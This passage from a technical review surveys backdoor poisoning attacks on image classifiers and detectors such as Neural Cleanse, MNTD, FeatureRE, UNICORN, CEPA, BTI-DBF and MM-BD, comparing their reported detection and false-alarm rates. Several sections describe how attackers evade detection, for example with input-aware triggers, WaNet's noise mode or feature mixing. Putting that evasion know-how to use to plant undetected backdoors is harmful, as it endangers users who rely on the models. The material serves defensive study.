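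CLEAR does worse when the attacker retrains all the layers, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the chosen image's features may then move away from its true class. Shafahi and colleagues had seen this in their own attack, where the boundary between the classes hardly moved but the chosen image's features moved across to the target class. If the features move far enough, no pocket remains around the image.

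This also weakens the paper's argument that an attacker who knows about CLEAR cannot easily avoid it. Zhu and colleagues write that moving the image's features into the target class would cause too many errors on normal images. They did not test this, and Shafahi and colleagues report that their attack did not reduce accuracy on other images. An attacker might therefore be able to encourage that movement.

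Computation time is also a problem when there are many classes. Each search takes less than a second on a laptop's graphics processor, so running ten searches for each of the 90 class pairs in a ten-class network takes at most about 15 minutes. A 1,000-class network has 999,000 pairs, and ten searches for each could take nearly four months at one second per search.

### Defenders who have the training data

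A defender with the training set can look for the altered images. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) relies on feature collision giving the altered frog images features similar to those of aeroplanes. For each training image, the program finds the k images with the most similar features and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. The defender does not need to know which aeroplane the attacker chose.

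Gradient matching does not require a feature collision, so it may not leave this clue. Geiping and colleagues found that their altered images had nearly the same feature distribution as clean ones, and that filters based on features did little better than random guessing. They had some success with differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training image and adds noise to the gradients. But reducing the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 15% lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 20 percentage points.

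Han and colleagues give the defender a few examples of the altered images. Their method, SAGE, assumes that a forensic expert has examined a small part of the training set and marked each image in it as clean or poisoned. The program gives every other training image i the score

score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i,j))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i,j))

Here j runs over the examined images, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The function sim measures how similar two images' features are. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, computes these features. The parameter τ sets how strongly the score depends on the closest matches. An image that resembles the known poisoned images gets a score near 1. SAGE fits no parameters to the examined images, because there are too few of them to train a classifier.

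SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three attacks on CIFAR-10: feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. After the defender removed the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE discarded less than 2% of the training set, or fewer than 1,000 images, so fewer than 520 of the discarded images were clean.

These results depend on someone having already found part of the attack. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with altered features and correct labels. Han and colleagues propose that the known examples could come from an investigation after an incident, which would put the defender in a similar position to an analyst who has captured images with a trigger.

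Xu and colleagues suggest protecting the most vulnerable inputs instead of searching for poison. One of their measures is the size of the smallest single training step that would make a clean network misclassify a given image as a given class. If a small step is enough, the image is probably easy to attack. The measure requires no poisoned examples, but it does require a clean network, which a defender with only a suspect model doesn't have.

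## What happens when the trigger is not the type assumed?

Neural Cleanse looks for a patch with a small mask, and PT-RED looks for an additive perturbation with a small Euclidean norm. An attacker can choose a trigger that is small by one of these measures and large by the other.

In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, each with three values between 0 and 1, a 3×3 patch covers only nine pixels. If it changes each of its 27 values by 0.5, the norm of the change is √27 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6. The chessboard of 3/255 covers half the image but has a norm of only 0.46. PT-RED needed an average norm of 1.24 for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes without a backdoor. The chessboard's norm is well below that and the patch's is about twice as large, so PT-RED should detect the chessboard and miss the patch, while a detector that counts pixels should detect the patch and miss the chessboard.

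### Five triggers and five detectors

Wang and colleagues ran this comparison in the paper that introduced MM-BD. They trained 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each of ten attacks. Each attack paired one of their five triggers (the chessboard, the single pixel, the noisy BadNets patch, the one-colour patch and the small blend) with either one source class or all nine other classes. A detection counted only if the detector also named the target class. They tested the patch and perturbation detectors already described, along with TND, a 2020 method with one version for defenders who have a few images and another for those who have none.

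The table shows the percentage of backdoored networks that each detector caught. The number before the slash is for attacks with one source class, and the number after it is for attacks with nine. The last column shows the percentage of 30 clean networks that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Chessboard | One pixel | BadNets patch | One-colour patch | Blend | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
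| Neural Cleanse | 67 / 100 | 57 / 37 | 93 / 97 | 90 / 77 | 37 / 33 | 43 |
| TABOR | 70 / 93 | 73 / 93 | 63 / 73 | 27 / 67 | 73 / 87 | 30 |
| ABS | 27 / 67 | 67 / 80 | 47 / 97 | 73 / 47 | 80 / 90 | 7 |
| TND | 10 / 27 | 47 / 83 | 20 / 33 | 7 / 3 | 40 / 57 | 50 |
| PT-RED | 100 / 97 | 93 / 100 | 23 / 13 | 17 / 23 | 47 / 63 | 23 |
| PT-RED or ABS | 100 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 57 / 97 | 77 / 57 | 87 / 97 | 33 |

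As expected from the two norms, PT-RED caught nearly every chessboard and missed most of the patches. Neural Cleanse caught nearly all the BadNets patches. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of TABOR and TND to the extra constraints these detectors place on the trigger's shape or colour. That is plausible for patches, but TABOR also caught 93% of the chessboards and single pixels with nine source classes, neither of which looks like the corner symbols it was designed to find.

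A defender who does not know the type of trigger can run two detectors and flag a network if either one flags it. In the last row, PT-RED and ABS together caught more than half of the networks in every group, but they also flagged ten of the 30 clean ones. (PT-RED alone flagged seven and ABS two, which makes nine at most, so the published figures must contain an error or come from separate runs.) Each additional detector brings its own false alarms and takes more time. On CIFAR-10, PT-RED took about 340 seconds per network and ABS about 50.

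### Misses that size does not explain

Neural Cleanse detected all 30 chessboard triggers with nine source classes, although the pattern covers half the image. This is probably because it measures a trigger's size by adding up the mask's values, which can be fractions, instead of counting pixels. With a white pattern, a mask value of 0.024 is enough to brighten a mid-grey pixel by 3/255. Over the 512 pixels of a faint chessboard, these values sum to about 12, which is close to the 9 for an opaque 3×3 patch.

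The results for the single-pixel trigger are harder to explain. The trigger is small by both measures, but Neural Cleanse caught only 57% of these backdoors with one source class and 37% with nine. It also caught only about a third of the backdoors that used a blended square, even though the square fits the formula that Neural Cleanse searches with and its mask sums to just 1.8 at 20% opacity.

Neural Cleanse may miss one-pixel triggers because of its success threshold, although Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to the type of trigger. Neural Cleanse requires a pattern that flips more than 99% of the images. With nine source classes, the chessboard and the BadNets patch both had attack success rates of 99.9%, so the attacker's own trigger meets this requirement. The rates were 98.4% for the one-colour patch, 96.9% for the blend and 91.3% for the single pixel. For these, the search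 has to enlarge the trigger or find a different pattern, and the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 77%, 33% and 37%. PT-RED requires a pattern that flips only 80% of the images, and it detected almost all the single-pixel triggers.

Results on the German traffic signs partly support this explanation. One-colour patches succeeded 95.8% of the time there, and Neural Cleanse caught only 20% of them, even though it was built for patches. PT-RED, which was not built for patches, caught 60%. But Neural Cleanse also missed more than a third of the blends on the same signs, which succeeded 100% of the time. A high success rate therefore seems to help Neural Cleanse but not to be enough on its own.

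The false alarms make the table even harder to interpret. Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of the 30 clean networks, but named the target in only 10 or 11 of every 30 networks with a blended trigger. A defender would learn very little from an alarm in that case.

Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, although they chose thresholds that favoured the older detectors. They also gave Neural Cleanse only ten images per class, which makes it easier to find a pattern that works on all of them, even in a clean network. Rivalry cannot fully explain the results, because the paper that introduced PT-RED shares three authors with this one, yet PT-RED flagged seven of 30 clean networks here and none of 25 in its designers' tests. The groups of networks are also small. If a detector catches ten of 30, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

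### Warps and triggers made for one image

A backdoored network usually responds to weak or partial copies of the trigger, so trigger inversion can succeed without finding the exact trigger. WaNet, the warping attack, has a "noise" training mode that removes this advantage. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker trains the network not to assign an image to the target class if it carries the trigger plus noise. Trigger inversion would then have to estimate the warp precisely, which they call almost impossible in practice.

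Nguyen and Tran, who designed WaNet, had earlier proposed the input-aware attack, which goes against the assumption that all images share a trigger. A generator network takes an image and produces a pattern for it. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, with three aims:

- The classifier stays accurate on clean images.
- Each pattern makes the classifier assign its own image to the target class.
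- The pattern made for one image does not work on others.

If the training achieves the third aim, no single generated pattern will flip many images, so a search for a shared trigger will find little. This should also weaken the transferability test, which counts how often a perturbation found for one image works on another. The attacker needs full control of the training to do this, and adding altered images to someone else's dataset is not enough.

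The label-smoothed attack has the same goal but uses several patterns. When the attacker adds one of these patterns to a training image, the image gets the target label only with some probability. Each pattern therefore has a low success rate on its own, and the attacker reaches a high success rate by adding all of them at test time. A detector that looks for a single pattern that nearly always works may not find one.

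The results for warps are better than this reasoning suggests. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared Neural Cleanse with their own detector. (This Wang is not the Wang of the MM-BD paper.) For each attack and dataset, they trained 60 backdoored networks, split evenly across four architectures. The table gives the percentage that Neural Cleanse detected.

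| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| small white square | 90 | 100 | 63 |
| large white square | 73 | 92 | 18 |
| blend, high transparency | 58 | 93 | 80 |
| blend, low transparency | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| WaNet warp | 87 | 40 | 72 |
| input-aware | 20 | 67 | 7 |

Neural Cleanse detected most of the warp backdoors on two of the three datasets. A warp has no mask, so the search must have found some other small pattern that the backdoored network responded to. BEAGLE's patch scanner missed every warp backdoor, but it accepted only patches within a narrow range of sizes, while Neural Cleanse accepts any pattern that is small compared with the patterns found for the other classes.

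Neural Cleanse did much worse against input-aware triggers. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.53, close to chance, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. The detection rate on traffic signs was much higher, at 67%, so even this attack does not always evade a search for a shared pattern.

The results for blends are also the reverse of those in the MM-BD paper, where Neural Cleanse missed about two-thirds of blends that covered nine pixels. Here it caught between 58% and 97% of blends that covered the whole image with random noise or Hello Kitty. If mask size alone determined detection, the nine-pixel blends would have been easier to catch. In a further test with white squares, Neural Cleanse did much worse once the square was larger than 12×12 pixels (14% of the image), which roughly matches the limits its designers found.

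TND's results differed even more between the two papers. It caught 20% to 33% of the BadNets patches in tests by Wang and colleagues, but 98% of the small white squares in tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues. The two teams used different patches, and the second also used the version of TND that needs no images.

### Learning from planted backdoors

A meta-classifier learns to recognise backdoored networks from examples, without searching for a trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a system called MNTD, which works as follows:

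1. The defender uses a small clean dataset to train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones, each with a different random trigger.
2. He feeds ten query images to every network and joins its outputs into a single list. With ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
3. He trains a small neural network to tell from this list whether a network has a backdoor. At the same time, he adjusts the query images by gradient descent so that the outputs become more informative.
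4. He feeds the finished queries to the suspect network and obtains a score.

The defender needs only the outputs of the suspect network, not its parameters. For handwritten digits, the preparation took about 14 hours. Checking a network then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Each new task needs a new set of 4,096 networks, so the method suits a marketplace that checks many models for the same task better than a user with a single model.

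MNTD's assumption about the trigger comes from step 1, which draws triggers from the mask formula for patches and blends. Most are squares of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels with random colours, opaque or partly transparent, and the rest are faint patterns over the whole image. The paper says that the defender makes no assumptions about the attack strategy, but it also notes that the formula does not cover every backdoor. It suggests adding new types to the training pool as they appear, which a defender can do only for types they know about.

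The method generalised well to triggers that fit the formula. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blends. For shapes not used in training, such as hearts, diagonals and a watermark, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.98. It also detected all-to-all attacks, with an AUC of 0.99, although every backdoor in its training pool had a single target class. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.52 on these attacks, because it looks for one class that differs from the others. The tests varied the trigger's shape and the attacker's goal and method of planting the backdoor, but none used a warp or an additive perturbation.

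Wang and colleagues tested MNTD on triggers from outside its training pool. It caught 83% of the BadNets patches and 77% to 87% of the blends, both of which resemble its training triggers, but only 30% of the one-colour patches. One-colour patches fit the same formula as the training triggers, but a square whose pixels are coloured at random almost never comes out in a single colour, so the training pool would have contained hardly any. MNTD flagged only 7% to 10% of the networks with a single-pixel backdoor, fewer than the 27% of clean networks it flagged.

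Resemblance to the training triggers does not explain every result, since MNTD caught 60% to 77% of the networks with chessboard triggers. The networks also differed in accuracy. Those in Wang and colleagues' tests classified about 91% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 61% for the suspect networks in the MNTD paper and 39% for the defender's own clean networks.

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea with up to ten learned patterns and needs no clean images to test a suspect model. The paper used different triggers for training and testing, but all of them were small patches. On traffic signs, patterns learned from networks with 7×7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5×5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. When the triggers were the same size, five patterns gave 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the architecture. Even a two-pixel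 change in width therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Their explanation is that each learned pattern becomes a collection of possible triggers, and a backdoored network responds to the one that resembles its own trigger. If that is right, the method should have trouble with a warp, because a warp is an operation on an image and cannot be part of a pattern.

Both teams found that an attacker who has the finished meta-classifier can train a network to evade it. MNTD's designers counter this by giving the small classifier random parameters, keeping them secret and tuning only the queries. Against attackers who knew the method but not those parameters, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task.

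### The same detector in different laboratories

Neural Cleanse appears in all these comparisons, and its results vary widely even for small patches on CIFAR-10. Its AUC was 0.54 in the MNTD paper and 0.95 in the test by Wang, Shi and colleagues. Kolouri and colleagues obtained 0.59 with their own simplified version, which assumed that the trigger's size was known. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between trigger types within a single paper. The teams used different networks, clean images and search settings, so detection rates from different papers cannot safely be compared.

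*DeBackdoor* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that papers evaluate detectors with different scenarios, attacks and data, and that the code for many is unpublished or unmaintained. The paper compares its detector with all the entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that gave every team the same scenario and evaluation data. It also covers eight kinds of attack, including patches, blends, colour filters and WaNet. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) similarly tests patches, blends, warps and sample-specific triggers. Neural Cleanse was originally tested only on patches, so newer detectors are at least tested on a wider range of triggers from the start.

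The test sets have also become larger. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models in its main benchmark, and sets its detection threshold to keep the false positive rate below 5%. With 426 clean models, an observed rate of 5% puts the true rate at roughly 3% to 7%, a far more precise estimate than 30 clean models can give. But the benchmark comes from the designers of a detector, HTell, so it is not an independent test.

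The closest thing to an independent test is TrojAI, the programme in which K-Arm competed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted its public leaderboard, and separate teams evaluated the detectors on withheld data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. The main competitor, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without giving it any inputs. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models for which the defender had reference models, but it became much less effective on large ones.

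The competitors, including designers of K-Arm and BEAGLE, helped to write the report, and both of those methods rely on trigger inversion. The programme also released datasets from which researchers could learn what kinds of trigger to expect. Its results therefore support trigger inversion mainly when the defender has some idea of the trigger's form.

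## Can trigger inversion be widened to cover many types?

Trigger inversion has to limit the pattern it searches for, because otherwise it finds a working pattern for every class, even in a clean network. To cover more types of trigger, researchers have replaced the fixed limits on mask size and pixel norm. Some methods vary the permitted size during the search, or measure the trigger's size in a representation other than pixels. Others let the trigger look different in every image, as long as it has the same effect inside the network.

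### Several sizes and strengths

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the adaptive adversarial probe (A2P) with Neural Cleanse on blends, warps and input-aware triggers. A2P makes a separate perturbation for each clean image, without aiming at a particular class. The resulting errors should be spread across many classes in a clean network, but a large share should fall on the target class in a backdoored one, because the attacker's training has made that class easy to reach.

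For an image x with true class y, the program looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ℓ(y, f(x + r⊙δ))

where r marks the region it may change and no pixel may change by more than ε. It adjusts both limits as it goes:

1. Let r cover the whole image, set ε to 4/255, perturb every image and record the share that the network misclassifies.
2. Use the median absolute deviation test to check whether the network's outputs favour one class abnormally. If they do, report a backdoor.
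3. Otherwise, keep only the half of the region where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels.
4. Raise ε until the share of misclassified images is close to its value in step 1, then return to step 2.
5. Stop when the region is smaller than 3% of the image.

Step 4 keeps the perturbations from becoming too strong. When Wang, Shi and colleagues allowed changes of 32/255 over the whole image, both clean and backdoored networks misclassified nearly every image. Their results also show why the program has to vary the limits on both strength and region size. At a strength of 8/255, blended triggers became easy to detect once the region was larger than 16×16 pixels, but patches did not show up at any size. In a region of 2×2 pixels, patches showed up as the strength increased, but blended triggers barely did.

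The table shows the percentage of backdoored networks that A2P detected. These are the same groups of 60 networks on which Neural Cleanse averaged 71%, 81% and 56%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| small white square | 97 | 98 | 73 |
| large white square | 93 | 93 | 48 |
| blend, high transparency | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| blend, low transparency | 98 | 100 | 100 |
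| WaNet warp | 90 | 88 | 78 |
| input-aware | 37 | 74 | 13 |

A2P does well on blends and warps but misses most input-aware triggers on two of the datasets. It also assumes that the errors go to one class, which should not happen in an all-to-all attack.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Wang, Shi and colleagues reported a backdoor when the anomaly index exceeded 3.5 on CIFAR-10, 6.5 on the traffic signs and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet, but they give no rule for setting it on a new dataset.

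### A few features that always agree

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) moved the limit from the image to the network's features. A successful trigger works whatever else is in the image, so they infer that it must set a small group of features to nearly the same values every time, and that these values decide the class regardless of the other features. Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for such a group.

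The program splits the network at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns the features into a class. A third network, F, takes an image and returns an altered version of it, and serves as the estimate of the trigger. For each class t, the program adjusts F and a feature mask m to minimise

ℓ(t, B((1−m)⊙A(x) + m⊙p))

Here p holds the average features of the altered images. The formula takes a clean image's features, overwrites those under the mask with p, and checks whether the result is classified as t. Three limits apply:

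- The altered image F(x) must stay close to x, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after preprocessing.
- The features under the mask must be nearly the same for all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

F is necessary because features, unlike pixels, have no natural range, so a search over features alone could find values that no image produces. The program reports a backdoor if the overwritten features make the model classify more than 80% of the clean images as t.

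Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored networks per attack and ten clean images per class. It detected all 20 networks with patch triggers, 18 with colour filters, 18 with WaNet warps and 19 with input-aware triggers. K-Arm also detected all 20 with patches, but none with colour filters, nine with warps and two with input-aware triggers.

FeatureRE still assumes that the backdoor's features are separate from the ones the network uses for ordinary images. Its designers built an attack that breaks this assumption by adding a term to the training loss that mixes the two. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Mixing the features also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%, which the designers take as support for their assumption. However, a user who does not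 know what accuracy to expect might well accept a network with 87% accuracy.

### Changing the space in which the trigger is small

The same group went further with Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*. UNICORN keeps the patch formula but applies it after transforming the image:

x' = Q((1−m)⊙P(x) + m⊙u)

P transforms the image, the mask m and pattern u replace part of the result, and Q transforms it back into pixels. If P and Q leave the image unchanged, this is the ordinary formula for a patch. With other transformations, a trigger that covers the whole picture can be small in the transformed image. For example, a chessboard trigger changes half the pixels, but if P were a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, the pattern would need only two numbers in each colour channel.

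The defender does not know which transformation suits the trigger, so the program learns P and Q, which are both neural networks, together with the mask and the pattern. It minimises the loss for class t under four limits:

- Applying P and then Q must return almost exactly the original image.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed image.
- The altered image must look like the original, with a structural similarity above 0.85. (This score is 1 for identical images.)
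- A small group of internal features from the altered image, 10% by default, must be enough to produce class t even when the remaining features come from a different clean image.

The last limit, on internal features, is the same assumption FeatureRE makes, and UNICORN depends on it heavily. A flexible P can make a harmless change small just as easily as a trigger, so the mask limit rules out much less than it does for pixels. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed the limit on internal features, the average success rate of the recovered triggers on new images fell from 94% to 65%, presumably because the search had found patterns that suited the defender's 100 images and worked less well on others. The transformation is needed too, since adding the same limit to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy on colour filters only from 52.5% to 55%.

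UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average across eight kinds of attack and nine network architectures, a figure that Reese and colleagues cite in the TrojAI report as evidence of the method's generality. All of these networks were backdoored, so the figure does not show whether the search would find equally good patterns in clean ones. UNICORN reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger works on more than 90% of images. In a separate detection test on CIFAR-10, it caught 19 of 20 patches, all 20 colour filters and 18 of 20 warps, while Neural Cleanse caught 19, two and eight respectively. This test left out the other five attacks, and the 90% threshold might be too high for some of them. In the main experiment, recovered triggers worked on only 82% to 88% of images for five of the 88 combinations of attack, dataset and architecture.

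UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. It trains P and Q for each possible target class, and Li, Wang and colleagues point out that detecting attacks with a single source class might require a separate P and Q for each of the 90 pairs of source and target classes in a ten-class task.

### A common shift inside the network

Li, Wang and colleagues argue that these extra networks are unnecessary. Their universal reverse-engineering defence, CEPA, allows completely different pixel changes from image to image but looks for a common change in the suspect network's own features. They reason that the network must turn the different pixel changes into a common signal to recognise the trigger.

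For each class t, CEPA minimises the average over the clean images of

−log p_t(x+δ_x) + λ‖h(x+δ_x) − h(x) − μ‖²

The perturbation δ_x belongs to one image, p_t is the probability of class t, and h gives the features at some internal layer. The first term is low when the network assigns the perturbed image to t. The second is low when the perturbation shifts the features by μ, which is the same for all images. The program alternates between improving the perturbations and resetting μ to the average shift. The perturbations stay small without a penalty on their size because the program starts them at zero and stops soon after they work on 90% of the images.

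Small pushes can also make a clean network misclassify every image, but those pushes should have little in common. CEPA therefore looks for a class where μ is unusually large, or where the spread of the individual shifts is unusually small compared with μ. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on four backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and one clean one. The table gives the anomaly index for each measure at two layers, with 2 as the usual threshold.

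| Layer and measure | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blend | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 5, size of μ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| layer 5, relative spread | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| layer 13, size of μ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| layer 13, relative spread | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

Scores at layer 5 separate the backdoored networks from the clean one, but scores at layer 13 miss the chessboard trigger completely. The paper proposes checking several layers and reporting a backdoor if, for example, any score reaches 2. That rule would falsely flag the clean network, which scored 2.02. In a further test on CIFAR-100, a network with a patch backdoor scored 28.44 at layer 5 and 0.52 at layer 10. The method still assumes that the trigger causes a common additive shift at a layer the defender examines. Five networks and one further dataset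 are far too few to show how often this assumption holds.

An attacker who controls the training can try to make the shifts vary. Li, Wang and colleagues trained such a network, and CEPA still detected it with a score of 46.36. But the attack was weak, with a success rate of 75% even though half the training data was poisoned. It also varied the shifts in the second-to-last layer, while CEPA examined layer 5, so an attack on layer 5 might do better.

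CEPA is slow, although the paper calls it scalable. It took about two hours to run on a CIFAR-10 network that took 20 minutes to train, and about 40 hours on CIFAR-100 with only two images per class.

### Starting from what clean images need

All four methods so far have to find signs of a backdoor without an example of one. But the defender has clean images, and *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses these to identify the features that the network needs for normal classification. The remaining features may belong to the backdoor. The paper's method, BTI-DBF, has two steps.

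The first step looks for a mask m over the features h(x). B is again the part of the network that turns features into a class. The program minimises the sum over the clean images of

ℓ(y, B(m⊙h(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1−m)⊙h(x)))

This favours a mask whose features are enough for a correct answer, while the remaining features give a wrong one. The second step trains a network G to alter images, by minimising the sum of

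‖m⊙(h(x) − h(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1−m)⊙(h(x) − h(G(x)))‖

G must leave the ordinary features unchanged and change the others as much as possible, while keeping G(x) within a fixed distance of x. Neither step uses a target class. The program identifies the target afterwards as the class the suspect network most often gives to the altered images. The program therefore needs one search instead of one per class, and took 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

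Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each attack and ran every method five times on each network. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the method identified the correct target class. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the label-consistent attack, all the poisoned images keep their correct labels. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
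|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| blend | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| label-consistent | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet warp | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| input-aware | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| BppAttack | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

In tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues, FeatureRE did hardly better than guessing on warps and input-aware triggers, whereas its designers reported 90% and 95%. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because FeatureRE's designers counted every backdoored network that the method flagged, while Xu, Huang and colleagues counted only those whose target class it identified correctly. Xu, Huang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. But the gap is so large that FeatureRE's original figures need independent confirmation.

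The perfect scores for BTI-DBF do not show that it can tell backdoored networks from clean ones, because the comparison included no clean networks. Some class will be the most common one in any network, with or without a backdoor. Xu, Huang and colleagues designed the method mainly for repair, by retraining the network on the altered images with their correct labels. They acknowledge that it relies to some extent on a separation between ordinary and backdoor features. When they tried two attacks that weaken this separation, the repair still cut the attack success rate to below 2%, but they did not test whether the method would have recognised the network as backdoored.

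### Later tests of BTI-DBF

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that nothing in the first step discourages a mask that keeps every feature. Such a mask gives correct answers on clean images, so the mask can fill up with ones. The second term then receives only zeros, which leaves no features for the backdoor. *BAN* also reports that BTI-DBF may fail on ordinary patches, because a patch's features stand out less from ordinary features than a warp's do. Xu, Huang and colleagues had reported a perfect score on patches. To correct the flaw, *BAN* proposes penalizing the size of the mask, much as Neural Cleanse does.

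BAN, the detector by Xu, Liu and colleagues, also tests the network's parameters. It multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1, choosing the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. In a clean network these errors spread over the classes, but in a backdoored network many of them fall on the target class. The result varied a lot between runs, so BAN also uses the corrected mask to remove the features that clean images need. If the remaining features send most images to one class, it reports a backdoor. They report an average detection rate 9.99% higher than that of BTI-DBF. BAN doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger, but it assumes that small changes to the weights will activate the backdoor.

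*REFINE* (2025) shows an example where BTI-DBF recovered a patch well but, for a blended trigger, returned a pattern very different from the real one. This does not necessarily contradict the perfect score for blends in the table, since a pattern can lead to the right class without looking like the trigger. The difference matters for a defender who wants to remove the trigger from incoming images, and *REFINE* argues for giving up inversion in that setting.

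A more recent attack, described in *Checkerboard* (2026), defeated the inversion itself. It uses correctly labelled training images to plant a faint pattern that covers the whole image. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, BTI-DBF's generated images were spread almost evenly across the classes, so they did not reveal the target. The defender had 5% of the clean data, as in the original tests. *Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF needs the trigger and the ordinary content to be in different places, whereas this pattern overlaps with the content everywhere. CEPA failed similarly on a chessboard at layer 13, though that was a different attack. It detected the same chessboard easily at layer 5, so BTI-DBF's use of late features may be part of the problem.

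### More triggers or fewer false alarms

The FeatureRE paper measures the effect of loosening the limits on a search. It uses 20 networks with input-aware backdoors and 20 clean ones, and changes one limit at a time.

| Limit | Setting | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| change to the image | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| | 0.15 | 19 | 1 |
| | 0.35 | 20 | 3 |
| share of features under the mask | 3% | 17 | 0 |
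| | 5% | 19 | 1 |
| | 10% | 19 | 2 |

The numbers are small, but the expected trade-off appears with both limits. Wang, Mei and colleagues call the method insensitive to these settings because its accuracy stays above 90%. But accuracy doesn't measure how many false alarms a defender would get for each real one when checking many models, most of them clean. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, the loosest limit on the image would produce about 15 false alarms for each real one, while the strictest might produce very few.

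According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI programme research on a method called GRASP found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. This is one reason the trade-off is not worse, because even a broad search can succeed by finding an approximate trigger, unless the attacker has trained the model not to respond to one, as in WaNet's noise mode.

False positive rates are hard to compare between the methods, because most of the papers tested few clean networks.

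| Method | Clean networks tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A2P | 60 for each attack and dataset | no rate given; average AUC of 0.87 to 0.99 by dataset |
| FeatureRE, main comparison | 40 | 2 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 1 |
| CEPA | 2 | 0 or 1, depending on the layers used |
| BTI-DBF, target-class test | none | – |

One false alarm in 20 clean networks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Narrower detectors did not consistently raise fewer false alarms on the same networks. In the *UNICORN* tests, K-Arm flagged none of the 20 and Neural Cleanse flagged one, but TABOR, which makes the most specific assumptions about the trigger's shape, flagged three.

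## Can a detector work without assuming any trigger type?

The methods in the last section mostly widen the search for a trigger but still look for a way to alter clean images. MM-BD, the type-agnostic detector by Wang and colleagues, measures how strongly the network can favor each class. For each one, it searches all possible inputs for the one that the network assigns to that class by the widest margin. If one class's margin is far larger than the others', MM-BD reports a backdoor. It uses no clean images and does not look for a trigger.

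### The largest margin of each class

A class's margin is its logit minus the largest other logit. For each class c, MM-BD estimates

M_c = max_x [g_c(x) − max_{k≠c} g_k(x)]

where g_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, and x can be any array of valid pixel values, whether or not it looks like a picture. The program works as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
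2. Change the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the margin of class c fastest, and clip any value that leaves the valid range. Repeat until the margin has almost stopped changing.
3. Do this from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin.
4. Repeat for every class.
5. Set aside the largest of these margins, M_max, and fit a gamma distribution to the rest as the null distribution.
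6. Compute p = 1 − G(M_max)^(K−1), where K is the number of classes and G(M_max) is the probability of a smaller margin under the null. If p is below 0.05, report a backdoor with that class as its target.

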